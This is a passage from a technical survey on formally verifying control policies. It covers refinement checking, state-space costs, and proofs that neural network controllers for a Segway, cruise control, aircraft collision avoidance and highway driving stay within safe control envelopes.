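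Conformal prediction is a related technique that predicts a limit for the next run. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe how it works. Give each of K recorded runs a score, with higher scores for worse runs, and sort them. The next run's score is then no higher than the one in position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 recorded crossings and δ = 0.001, the position is 999, the worst score recorded. If the score measures how close the robot came to a car, the next crossing will be no closer than the closest so far, with probability at least 0.999. With fewer recordings, the method gives no limit at all for that δ. The next crossing must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a change in the traffic invalidates the guarantee. And the guarantee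 covers one crossing, so it leaves the problem of 10,000 visits where it was.

### Distances between policies

A yes-or-no relation is awkward when probabilities are only approximately known. If a specification requires a rate of exactly 0.001, a robot with a rate of 0.00101 fails. Yuan and colleagues found that a model can give the same token different probabilities on two chips, so it may not match itself exactly. A behavioural distance replaces the yes-or-no result with a number that is zero for systems that behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges.

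One common version compares single steps. Two Markov chains have a one-step error of at most ε if a relation pairs their states so that, from any pair, the probabilities of moving to matching states differ by at most ε in total, counting only the excess on one side. Over n steps, the probability of any event can differ between the chains by at most nε. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) uses interval probabilities to reduce the one-step error when replacing a large chain with a smaller one.

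Such a number is a poor measure of safety because it does not distinguish dangerous differences from harmless ones. Policy C differs from Policy A only on occupied readings, by 0.001. A hesitant version of A that waits at one clear reading in ten has a distance of 0.1 from A, a hundred times greater, but is perfectly safe. Ranking the two robots by their distance from A would favour Policy C, even though it will almost certainly go in front of a car within 10,000 occupied readings.

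Some distances also give less weight to later steps, which can hide a late catastrophe. With a discount of 1% per step, a difference at step 1,000 counts only about 0.00004 times as much as the same difference at the start, so a robot that behaved perfectly for 999 steps and then drove into traffic would appear almost identical to Policy A.

Counting only the probability of forbidden actions would avoid the first problem, but that amounts to writing an interval specification. A distance is more useful when it is tiny and the reference policy is known to be safe. If a compressed network stays within one in a billion of Policy A in every state, its probability of ever going on "occupied" over 10,000 steps is at most one in 100,000.

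## What the state space costs

A person can check the robot at the crossing by hand because its specification has only three states. For larger systems, whether a computer can finish the check depends mainly on how many states it has to visit. That number can grow exponentially with the size of the specification and with the number of variables in the policy and its environment.

### The standard algorithm

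A refinement checker can't list every trace, so it searches through pairs of states. It first normalises the specification, which means making it deterministic. Each state of the normalised specification is a set U, containing all the states that S could be in after some trace. If the next event is a, the next set is

U′ = {q′ : S can move from some q in U to q′ by a}

where S may also take internal steps before and after a. If no state in U allows a, then U′ is the empty set ∅, and S cannot produce the trace.

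In the earlier candy machine example, the machine that secretly chooses a sweet is in one of two states after it receives a shilling, and each state offers a single sweet. Normalisation puts both states into one set, which allows either sweet. The other machine, which offers both sweets, therefore passes, although neither state alone could match it.

The checker then explores the product of the normalised specification and the implementation. A state of the product is a pair (U, p), where p is a state that I can reach by the same trace that led to U. For each step of I, the checker computes the next pair, leaving U unchanged if the step is internal. I refines S exactly when the search never reaches a pair whose first part is ∅. With Policy C, the search finds these three pairs in a row:

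1. ({q₀}, awaiting a reading)
2. ({q_o}, has read "occupied"), after the event "occupied"
3. (∅, awaiting a reading), after the event "go"

The violating trace is therefore ⟨occupied, go⟩. A breadth-first search, which tries all shorter traces before any longer one, finds the shortest violation.

The stronger CSP relations need only small changes to the check. For stable-failures refinement, at every pair where p is stable, the checker also compares what p can refuse with what the states in U can refuse. For failures-divergences refinement, it doesn't search past any set U that contains a diverging state, since S then permits everything that follows.

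### Where nondeterminism costs most

Suppose a belt carries parcels past a camera, which reads "pass" or "fail" for each one. A robot further along may pick up a parcel only if the 20th-from-last reading was "pass". Picking a parcel clears the belt, and the process starts again.

A specification with choices needs only 21 states, numbered 0 to 20. In state 0, S accepts any reading and stays there, but on "pass" it may instead move to state 1, which represents a guess that the robot will pick this parcel. Each further reading moves S to the next state until it reaches state 20, which allows only "pick" and leads back to state 0. S permits a trace if at least one series of guesses produces it.

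Without nondeterministic choices, a specification has to record in its state which of the last 20 readings were "pass". This takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and normalisation creates all of them. Lengthening the belt by one parcel adds one state to the version with choices and doubles the number of states in the deterministic version.

Only hidden choices in the specification can make the search exponentially larger. Choices in the implementation, such as those of an unpredictable policy, only add steps, because the search follows each of the implementation's steps separately. The specification of the crossing has no hidden choices, so normalisation adds only ∅.

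No known algorithm avoids the exponential cost in every case. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* cites a 1990 paper by Kanellakis and Smolka for the result that trace refinement is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Trace refinement also belongs to PSPACE, because an algorithm can guess a violating trace one event at a time and store only the current pair, which takes one bit for each state of S plus the current state of I. Savitch's theorem shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic search that needs at most the square of that memory. Trace refinement is therefore PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

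Checking simulation takes much less computation. A simple algorithm starts with every pair of a state of I and a state of S. It deletes any pair in which I can take a step that S cannot match with a step leading to a remaining pair, and repeats this until nothing changes. If I has m states and S has n, there are mn pairs, so the algorithm takes polynomial time. I refines S if the pair of start states remains at the end.

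But simulation is stricter than trace inclusion, and can fail even when S permits all of a policy's traces. Suppose a robot at the belt commits to the first parcel that passes, counts the readings and picks that parcel. S can match it by guessing at the same moment, so simulation succeeds after considering at most 21 × 21 = 441 pairs. A second robot remembers the last 20 readings and decides only when a parcel reaches it, perhaps picking it only if most of the parcels behind it failed. S permits all of this robot's traces too, but simulation fails because S would have to guess as the parcel passes the camera, and later readings could then lead the robot to do the opposite.

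A failed simulation may thus be a false alarm, and it doesn't supply a violating trace. Learned policies with memory probably resemble the second robot more often than the first, since nothing in training forces a network to commit early. It makes sense to try simulation first and run the complete algorithm if it fails.

### Antichains

The complete algorithm can often skip most of the pairs. Suppose the search has found two pairs, (U, p) and (V, p), with the same implementation state p, and every state in U is also in V. The specification then allows every trace from V that it allows from U, and perhaps more. Any trace from p that is forbidden from V is also forbidden from U, so the checker can discard (V, p) without missing a violation. An antichain is a collection in which no pair makes another redundant in this way.

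While the robot that commits itself early is counting, the parcels behind the chosen one can have any combination of readings. Each combination gives a different set, so a plain search visits 1,048,576 pairs. But the smallest set at each count is the one where all the parcels behind the chosen one failed, and it makes the others redundant. If the checker keeps an antichain and tries "fail" before "pass", it visits only 21 pairs, one for each state of the robot. The antichain saves nothing with the second robot, because each combination of readings is a different state of that robot's memory.

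In *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking*, Laveaux, Groote and Willemse examined three antichain algorithms that Wang and colleagues had published in 2012. The algorithm for failures-divergences refinement was wrong because it could report that refinement did not hold when the specification diverged at the start, although every implementation refines such a specification. The 2012 paper's definitions of failures-divergences and stable-failures refinement also differed from the standard ones. The algorithm for trace refinement was correct, and the one for stable-failures refinement was correct under the standard definition.

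All three algorithms were also slower than they needed to be. They recorded a pair only when they took it from the queue of pairs to explore, so the queue could contain many copies of the same pair. In a chain of n states with k different events between neighbours, the queue of a breadth-first search could grow in proportion to kⁿ. The collection of recorded pairs could also contain redundant ones, so it wasn't always an antichain. Laveaux and colleagues corrected this by recording each pair as soon as the search discovers it.

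The comparison of the old and new algorithms for stable-failures refinement used an industrial control system and six data structures shared by parallel processes. With breadth-first search and a 16 GB memory limit, the old algorithm finished two of the seven checks and the new one all seven. The table gives three of these checks.

| Model | States in I | Old algorithm | New algorithm | New algorithm, S minimised first |
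|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control system | 24,551 | 296 s | 0.17 s | 0.17 s |
| Shared set | 234,332 | out of memory | 22.7 s | 1.6 s |
| Shared stack | 205,634 | out of memory | 353 s | 11.7 s |

The old algorithm did much better with depth-first search, which follows one trace as far as possible before trying another. With this search order, the new algorithm cut the time from 1.36 to 0.15 seconds for the industrial system, but only from 148 to 138 seconds for the shared stack.

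The last column shows the effect of first merging specification states that behave alike. For the shared stack, this took 0.24 seconds and reduced the specification from 87,389 states to 7,988. The exponential growth possible in theory did not appear in these tests. Even for the stack, the antichain in the breadth-first search held at most 214,795 pairs, only slightly more than the number of states in the implementation.

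### The largest explicit checks

FDR (Failures Divergence Refinement) is the most widely used refinement checker for CSP. It normalises the specification, then searches the product breadth first. In *FDR3*, Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues describe a version that divides the search among many processor cores. They say that normalising a large specification takes a lot of computation, but that specifications are usually fairly small.

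In the largest of one set of tests, the refinement checker FDR handled a problem with 19.8 billion states and 67.3 billion transitions. The check took about 7.3 hours on a 16-core server and used almost 300 GB of storage, most of it on disk. FDR keeps the pairs of states it has visited in a sorted structure that works efficiently on disk. Three other tools, Spin, DiVinE and LTSmin, ran out of memory on the same problem, although they were up to three times faster than FDR on problems that fitted into memory.

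A cluster of computers can check larger state spaces, up to trillions of states according to the University of Oxford's manual for FDR. On a cluster of 64 computers, the Oxford team found that speed rose in proportion to the number of computers used.

Even these state counts correspond to few variables. A system with 35 independent yes-or-no variables has 2³⁵ states, or about 34 billion, which is more than the largest test on one server visited. A trillion is slightly less than 2⁴⁰, so moving from the server to a cluster allows five or six more such variables. A policy whose memory consists of two 32-bit numbers can have 2⁶⁴ memory states, almost a billion times as many as the server visited.

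### Formulas instead of lists of states

A symbolic checker describes whole sets of states with a formula and uses a solver to search them. Jöbstl's checker, described earlier, uses constraint and SMT solvers. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers or other data has a solution.

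Suppose the crossing robot counts clear readings in a 64-bit variable n. It waits on every occupied reading, and goes on "clear" if n is at least 2. To look for a forbidden step, the checker asks the solver for a solution of

reading = occupied ∧ answer = go ∧ (answer = go ⇒ (reading = clear ∧ n ≥ 2))

Without trying any value of n, the solver can detect that the reading would have to be both "occupied" and "clear", so one short query covers 2⁶⁴ memory states.

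The cost now depends on how hard the formula is to solve. If the solver does find a forbidden step, the search for a way to reach it can still run into the old problem of too many states. Jöbstl sped up the process in four ways:

- choosing which variables and values the solver tries first;
- finding the changed part of a mutant more quickly;
- computing the reachable states in advance;
- incremental solving, which keeps the solver's work from one query for use in the next.

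These changes cut run times by up to 90% compared with her first version. Aichernig, Jöbstl and Tiran (2015), in *Model-based mutation testing via symbolic refinement checking*, report a 97% reduction compared with earlier implementations. One industrial case went from over six hours to under three minutes. Earlier attempts with an explicit checker, which stores states one by one, had run into state-space explosion, the exponential growth in states as a model gains variables or components.

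Reusing solver work between queries would probably help less with a learned policy than with mutation testing. Mutation testing compares one original with many nearly identical mutants, so the solver can reuse much of its work. Retraining usually changes all of a network's parameters at once, which leaves less to reuse. A query about a policy also has to include the network itself, so even a single query can require a lot of computation.

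### Building only what the policy reaches

A fixed policy rules out most of the actions available in each state, so a checker can ignore everything those actions would have led to. COOL-MC builds its models this way. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) compared these models in *COOL-MC* with the full ones, in which every action remains possible. Gross (2026) made the same comparison in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* for a model of hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

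| Environment | States: full model | States: with policy | Transitions: full model | Transitions: with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

The savings range from enormous to nearly nothing. In collision avoidance, an agent must stay clear of two obstacles on a grid of 100 squares. The three objects can be placed in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, and all of them remain reachable because the policy controls only the agent and can't rule out positions of the obstacles. A robot at a busy crossing has the same problem, because its policy doesn't control the traffic.

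The policy still removed three quarters of the transitions in collision avoidance, which made the check feasible on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The model checker Storm ran out of memory on the full model, but with the policy applied, building the model took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. The check also finished on an 11 × 11 grid, but on a 12 × 12 grid, with nearly three million states, it failed after the tool had spent almost two hours building the model.

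The sepsis model comes from about 17,000 patient records. Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The check gave a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model.

A policy that samples its actions with softmax removes much less of the state space, since it can in principle reach every state that any policy could reach. Gross and Spieker still found in their tests that the full model was larger than the one built with the sampling policy. They also point out that a result from the full model only bounds what the trained policy will do.

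Predicate abstraction reduces the number of states further by grouping states for which the same statements, called predicates, are true. For the crossing, two predicates might be "The reading is occupied" and "The robot is moving", which give at most four groups. The checker adds a step from one group to another if, in at least one state of the first group, the policy picks an action that can lead to a state in the second. The grouped model can therefore do everything the real system can and perhaps more, like the intermediate model M in stepwise refinement. If it can't reach a group containing a violation, the policy is safe in the model of its environment. Otherwise, the violation may be real or may result from the grouping.

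*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2022 method by Vinzent and colleagues that applies predicate abstraction to neural policies for planning problems. The method outperformed predicate abstraction that ignored the policy, and it worked on more problems than listing the states one by one. But it needs manually supplied predicates, the network's parameters and a formal model of the problem. Most of its optimisations also work only for networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

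The specification can make the state space large even if the policy's model is small. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) discuss requirements on whole runs, written in temporal logic. The checker translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the model of the policy and its environment. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system, and Marzari et al. call this kind of formal verification intractable for long runs or for policies with many input variables.

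Most existing tools avoid the problem by examining one decision at a time. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, only three of the listed methods consider several steps. For a rule like the one at the crossing, checking single decisions is enough, since the robot only has to answer "wait" after every "occupied". But a proof about single decisions can't show that a robot halfway across the road will get out of the way of a car that arrives three seconds later.

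### What memory adds

COOL-MC handles only policies without memory. Storing the history in the current state gets around this, but as Gross notes, it adds states and transitions. If the sepsis policy also used the patient's previous state, the model could grow from 717 states to as many as 717² = 514,089. Including one more previous state could bring it to 369 million.

The state space is much larger for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion different texts of two tokens, which FDR could handle on one server. There are 125 trillion texts of three tokens, over 6,000 times the number of states in FDR's largest single-server test, and 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, texts of ten tokens. An agent's accumulated text can run to many thousands of tokens.

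Building only the reachable texts doesn't shrink the state space much, because a model that samples with softmax can produce any text. Even with greedy decoding, user messages and tool results can differ at every step.

One option is to restrict what the policy can remember. If the program around a language model discards the conversation and gives the model only a short summary with a few possible values, the combined system has few states, and a tool like COOL-MC can list them all. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. The alternative is to keep the full memory and reason about large groups of texts at once, such as all those in which the user has said "stop". The specification may need only two or three such groups, but somebody has to prove that the network's output has the required property for every text in a group.

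### Proof instead of enumeration

A mathematical proof can cover any number of states by following the structure of a program. Suppose the crossing robot runs a handwritten program that begins with "if the reading is occupied, answer wait". The proof that the robot never goes when the reading is "occupied" takes one line, however much memory the rest of the program uses.

Refinement proofs for real software have been slow and expensive to write. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel (the central part of the system). It shows that the kernel's code does only what an abstract specification permits, and it took about 20 person-years.

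Language models can now write proofs about programs, which should reduce the work involved. A computer can check each proof, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote it. They still have to read the property the model proved and decide whether it is the one they want, because a correct proof of a weak property is easy to mistake for a strong guarantee.

These proofs are about ordinary code, where programmers usually have a reason for each line and a proof can often follow those reasons. The parameters of a trained network come with no such explanation. Easier proofs about code therefore help verify the program that runs the network, but they don't directly make the network itself easier to verify. If that program masks "go" on every occupied reading, a proof that no path through the code skips the mask is enough to show that the robot obeys the crossing rule.

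## Refinement proofs for neural network controllers

A mask makes a robot obey a rule without any proof about its network. Two groups of researchers have proved refinement for trained networks themselves. One compares a network with the conventional controller it is meant to replace. The other compares a network with a list of the safe actions in each state, and its proofs also cover the motion of the vehicle that the network steers.

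### A network as a process

In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network in Circus, a language that adds data to CSP. Each neuron is a process that multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), so each passes on its total, or zero if the total is negative. They run in parallel and exchange numbers through hidden events, so an outside observer sees only the network taking in its inputs, producing its outputs and starting again.

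The refinement checker FDR can't handle real numbers, so Attala and colleagues use Isabelle, a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step. They represent the network in Isabelle by a contract with three parts: the condition under which the network doesn't diverge (which always holds), what it may refuse while it waits, and what it has done by the end of a round. Their comparison therefore covers refusals as well as traces, as failures refinement does.

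Even so, a trained network will almost never refine a conventional controller. If the controller outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.497, the network has produced an event that the specification doesn't contain, and refinement fails at the first output. Attala and colleagues solve this by widening the specification:

I conforms to S within ε if and only if Approx(ε, S) ⊑ I

Approx(ε, S) can do everything S can. Wherever S sends a value v on one of the chosen channels, Approx(ε, S) may send any value from v − ε to v + ε. Events on all other channels must match exactly.

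The drawback is that safety properties now carry over from Approx(ε, S) and not from S. Suppose the specification for the road crossing sets the robot's speed and requires it to be 0 when the road is occupied. With ε = 0.085 metres per second, a robot that creeps forward at 0.08 metres per second conforms, and after a minute it is almost five metres into the road. An engineer who relies on conformance has to prove the safety property again for the widened specification.

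### From conformance to a solver query

Comparing hundreds of parallel processes event by event would be laborious, so Attala and colleagues prove two theorems that replace the comparison with arithmetic. The first applies to controllers that read all their inputs, give all their outputs and remember nothing between rounds. Let N(x) be the network's output on input x. If the specification allows exactly one output F(x) for each input, the network conforms whenever

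|N(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every x

with the same condition for each output if there are several.

The theorem is sound, but an engineer can use it only when the specification determines the output almost completely. Suppose the robot may move at any speed from 0 to 1 on "clear", and the network outputs 0.3. The network conforms, since 0.3 is a permitted speed. But the theorem requires the network's output to be within ε of every output the specification permits, including 1, so this condition fails for any ε below 0.7.

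The second theorem prepares the problem for Marabou, a solver that decides whether a network has an input in a given range whose output satisfies given linear conditions. It requires every input to be bounded and F to be monotonic, meaning that larger inputs never give a smaller output. The engineer divides the range of inputs into intervals. On an interval from l to u, F(x) must lie between F(l) and F(u), so Marabou only has to look for an x in the interval with

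N(x) ≥ F(l) + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F(u) − ε − δ

If Marabou finds no counterexample on any interval, the network conforms. The queries include a small number δ because Marabou can't express strict inequalities, so a network that passes could have an error slightly larger than ε, though smaller than ε + δ. The intervals have to be narrow because no network can pass if F rises by more than about 2ε across one of them. A smaller tolerance therefore requires more intervals and more queries.

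### The Segway study

Attala and colleagues applied the method to a controller for a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The conventional controller computes a correction from the error in the vehicle's angle and the change in that error. The network that replaces it takes the same two inputs and has one hidden neuron and one output neuron, with five trained parameters. With 100 intervals, δ set to one millionth and inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they used Marabou and Isabelle to establish conformance with ε = 0.085, or 8.5% of the scale.

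The queries may not have covered every input. Dividing two input ranges into 100 intervals each gives 100² = 10,000 combinations. Attala and colleagues describe one query per interval, and their formula uses the same index for the inputs and the intervals. If each query confined both inputs to the same interval, the 100 queries would cover only 1% of the combinations. No query would cover an angle error of 0.1 with a change of 0.9, for instance.

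The gap would be easy to close for this network. Running 10,000 small queries is feasible, and if the conventional controller is linear, an even shorter check is possible. A network with one hidden and one output neuron is linear on each of at most three parallel strips of the input square, so its difference from a linear controller is largest at a corner of a strip, and there are at most eight such corners. But the number of queries grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 intervals each would need ten billion queries.

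The method is also limited in what it can express. A full version of this type of controller keeps a running total of past errors, but a controller without memory can use that total only if something else computes it and supplies it as an input. Monotonicity excludes many sensible specifications, such as one requiring a robot to steer away from an obstacle on whichever side it appears and to go straight when there is none.

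Tolerances also add up. If I conforms to M within ε₁ and M conforms to S within ε₂, we can conclude only that I conforms to S within ε₁ + ε₂. Four steps of 0.085 each would allow an error of 0.34, about a third of the scale, which makes stepwise development much less attractive. Errors can also accumulate over time, because the relation compares outputs for the same input. A robot whose speed is always 0.085 metres per second too high conforms in every round, but after 100 seconds it is 8.5 metres from where the conventional controller would have put it. Attala and colleagues leave the propagation of such errors to future work.

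Most importantly, the model does not include the Segway itself. The result therefore shows that the network's commands stay close to those of the conventional controller, but not that the vehicle stays upright.

### Control envelopes

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The method uses a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that lists every action allowed in each state. VerSAILLE starts with a proof that a vehicle following the envelope stays safe for unlimited time, whichever allowed actions it takes. Then it checks that the network outputs only allowed actions. The envelope is the specification S, and the network has to refine it.

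*CESAR* (2023) gives the example of a train that must stop before the end of its track. The envelope always allows braking, and it allows acceleration only when the remaining distance is large enough. It leaves everything else open, such as comfort and energy use, because training can settle those.

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. A program in this logic can assign an arbitrary value to a variable, test a condition, choose between two branches, repeat itself any number of times, or let variables change according to a differential equation. The usual model is a loop in which the controller picks an action and the vehicle then moves for at most T seconds. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

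### The cruise-control example

Teuber and colleagues explain their method with a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars. Let v be the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when the rear car is catching up, and let a be the rate at which v changes. Full braking by the rear car gives a = B. (The published formulas switch between two sign conventions for acceleration. Here a positive a always works towards widening the gap.)

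If the rear car is catching up and brakes fully, the gap shrinks by v²/2B before the two speeds are equal. A crash is therefore avoidable as long as

p > 0 and 2Bp > v²

This condition is the invariant. The published version has ≥ instead of the second >, but that would allow the gap to shrink to exactly zero.

The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other a within the car's limits if the car could keep it up for T seconds and still brake in time:

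2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)²

The first bracket is the gap after T seconds, and the second is its rate of change at that time. A further condition excludes values of a for which the gap would close and reopen within those T seconds.

The invariant holds forever because the quantity 2Bp − v² stays positive. It changes at the rate 2v(B − a), which is zero under full braking, so a positive value stays positive. For every other allowed action, the two conditions ensure that the quantity is still positive when the next decision is due.

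In the experiments, T is 0.1 and B is 100. When the gap is p = 10 and closing with v = −40, the invariant holds because 2Bp = 2,000 exceeds v² = 1,600. The envelope forbids coasting (a = 0), because the left side of its condition would be 1,200 and the right side 1,600. It also forbids a = 40, which gives 1,240 and 1,296, but allows a = 50, which gives 1,250 and 1,225. The network therefore has to choose a value of about 47 or more, and training determines the exact value.

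### Why one step is enough

To verify a network N that computes a from p and v, VerSAILLE needs only one statement about it:

for all p and v, if the invariant holds, then the envelope allows a = N(p, v)

A solver searches for a counterexample, which is a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If none exists, the car satisfies the invariant at every decision, by induction. It starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. In any such state the network picks an allowed action, and the proof about the envelope shows that the car will then satisfy the invariant at the next decision. The argument therefore doesn't require computing which states the car can reach.

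Checking single decisions is enough here because the invariant admits only states from which the car can still stop in time.

This convenience means that a network can fail the check because of a bad decision in a state it would never reach, since the invariant usually covers such states too. The method also needs an envelope, and finding one requires an understanding of the physics. Like other safety specifications, an envelope can be satisfied by a useless policy, such as one that always brakes the car fully.

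A solver needs a formula, but an envelope is a program, so a technique called ModelPlex derives from the envelope a formula that relates the values of the variables before and after a decision. The formula is true only if the envelope could have made the same decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) lists three uses for such a monitor formula. A program can evaluate it while the car drives and switch to a fallback controller whenever the network picks a forbidden action. A shield can use it to choose the network's most probable allowed action, much as a mask does. VerSAILLE uses it before the car drives, to prove that the network never picks a forbidden action.

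### What the queries cost

A ReLU is either on or off, and once the status of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. A solver can therefore treat the network as a collection of linear pieces, but there can be a huge number of them. A network with 270 ReLUs has 2²⁷⁰, or about 10⁸¹, combinations of on and off. Most of them can't occur, but in the worst case the work still doubles with each added ReLU.

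Envelopes add a second difficulty, because stopping distances involve the square of the speed and most network solvers handle only linear conditions. Solvers for general arithmetic can handle squares but perform poorly on networks. Teuber and colleagues tried six of these general solvers on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. Three ran for 12 hours without an answer, one ran out of memory, and two returned "unknown".

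Their own tool, N³V, combines the two kinds of solver. It replaces each curved boundary with straight lines guaranteed to enclose it, divides the input space into parts, and gives each part to a linear network solver. Some of the resulting counterexamples are false alarms caused by the straight lines. Because the network is linear around each counterexample, N³V can give the original curved condition to an exact solver with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. Having few unknowns matters because the exact method's running time is doubly exponential in their number. N³V also avoids examining the same part of the input space repeatedly. For one aircraft network, multiplying out the conditions could have produced 39 trillion cases, while N³V needed about 19,000 queries.

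The result is sound and complete for ReLU networks, so N³V reports a problem exactly when there is one. It took between 47 seconds and five minutes on the cruise-control networks, and found that the one with 256 ReLUs output forbidden actions on about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained this network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. N³V then proved the new network safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and hardly changing, a situation in which an emergency brake can take over.

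The usual alternative is to calculate which states the car can reach over time. Four tools of this kind were run on 0.009% of the retrained network's input space. Three reached no conclusion. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove the network safe for a tenth of a second, whereas N³V took 124 seconds to prove it safe for the whole input space and unlimited time. The comparison somewhat favors N³V, because N³V starts from an invariant that people have already proved. When Teuber and colleagues gave NNV the same invariant, they had to approximate its curved edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then also reported that the original network was safe in a part of its input space where it is known to crash.

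### Aircraft, airships and highways

The largest test of VerSAILLE used networks that researchers had trained to imitate a collision-avoidance system, which advises a pilot to climb, to descend or not to do one of these. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs. The networks have no memory, so the surrounding program stores the previous advice and uses it to select the next network. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope from earlier work and required the planes never to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They considered intruders in level flight up to 40 seconds away.

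| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Unsafe regions | Hours to first region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
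| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network tells the pilot to climb, then to descend, and the planes nearly collide six seconds later. The long run times come from listing every unsafe region; finding just one took between about 2 and 83 minutes.

The two successful proofs establish safety only in a limited sense. They don't cover the advice "clear of conflict", and both networks can fail when the intruder is climbing or descending. The proofs also don't show that the whole system is safe, because as soon as either network advises the pilot to climb or descend, one of the unsafe networks takes over.

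A controller can perform well in tests and still be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind hardly ever produces.

Prebet and colleagues had a similar experience with a car on a highway. Their envelope lets the car behind choose any acceleration that leaves it room to stop, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The network scores the actions "brake", "idle" and "accelerate" rather than outputting an acceleration, and the car takes the action with the highest score. They therefore wrote an intermediate model M with these three scores, and KeYmaera X proved within seconds that M refines the envelope. The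 proof failed at the remaining step, from M to the trained network. In 3.6 hours, N³V, now called NCubeV, found 14,917 regions with forbidden actions.

A forbidden action does not always lead to a crash, because the envelope is based on the worst case for the other car's behavior. In simulations started from these regions, Prebet and colleagues found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. They then trained a smaller network on harder traffic. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but the solver found 11,059 unsafe regions.

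The monitor formula worked much better than retraining. In traffic where the front car brakes hard, the first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. With either the monitor or the shield, the same network never crashed, and its average reward tripled. Adding either one is the obvious remedy for a network that fails verification, provided there is always a safe action to switch to.

### Allowing for rounding

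VerSAILLE's original proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extend the method to the rounded arithmetic that chips use, and they find that some envelopes fail under rounding.

Their simplest example is a robot that can only roll towards a wall. At a distance p, it picks a speed v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, where T is the time until its next decision, so that it can't run into the wall before then. When p is 0, the only allowed speed is 0, and the slightest error pushes the robot into the wall. The robot has to be able to back away, because even if it stops earlier, errors in later rounds can use up the remaining distance.

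The cruise-control envelope has the same weakness. Its proof is correct but assumes that full braking has a strength of exactly B, which keeps 2Bp − v² constant. If the brakes deliver slightly less while the gap is closing, this quantity shrinks, and a car at the edge of the invariant leaves it.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert define robustness as a game. One player chooses the control action, and the other then disturbs it by up to δ and also decides how the surroundings behave. An envelope is robust if the first player can keep the system safe forever. Every state must then offer at least one action that is safe under all disturbances. The network has to meet a stricter requirement, since whichever action it chooses must be safe under all of them. For a robot that can back away and a network f, this becomes

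for all p ≥ 0 and all e between −δ and δ: p − T(f(p) + e) ≥ 0

which an existing network solver can check.

With a revised envelope, the cruise-control network passed for errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 for exact arithmetic. The two safe aircraft networks also passed for a much smaller error, in 19 and 27 minutes. The tool Daisy then generated code for a chip and guaranteed that the code's rounding errors stay below δ. This took about an hour and a half for cruise control. The cruise-control proof covers only errors in the network's output, although the same framework can represent inaccurate sensors.

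This treatment of error is the reverse of Attala and colleagues'. They widen the specification, whereas Teuber, Lohar and Beckert in effect widen the implementation and leave the specification alone:

Approx(ε, S) ⊑ I compared with S ⊑ Approx(δ, I)

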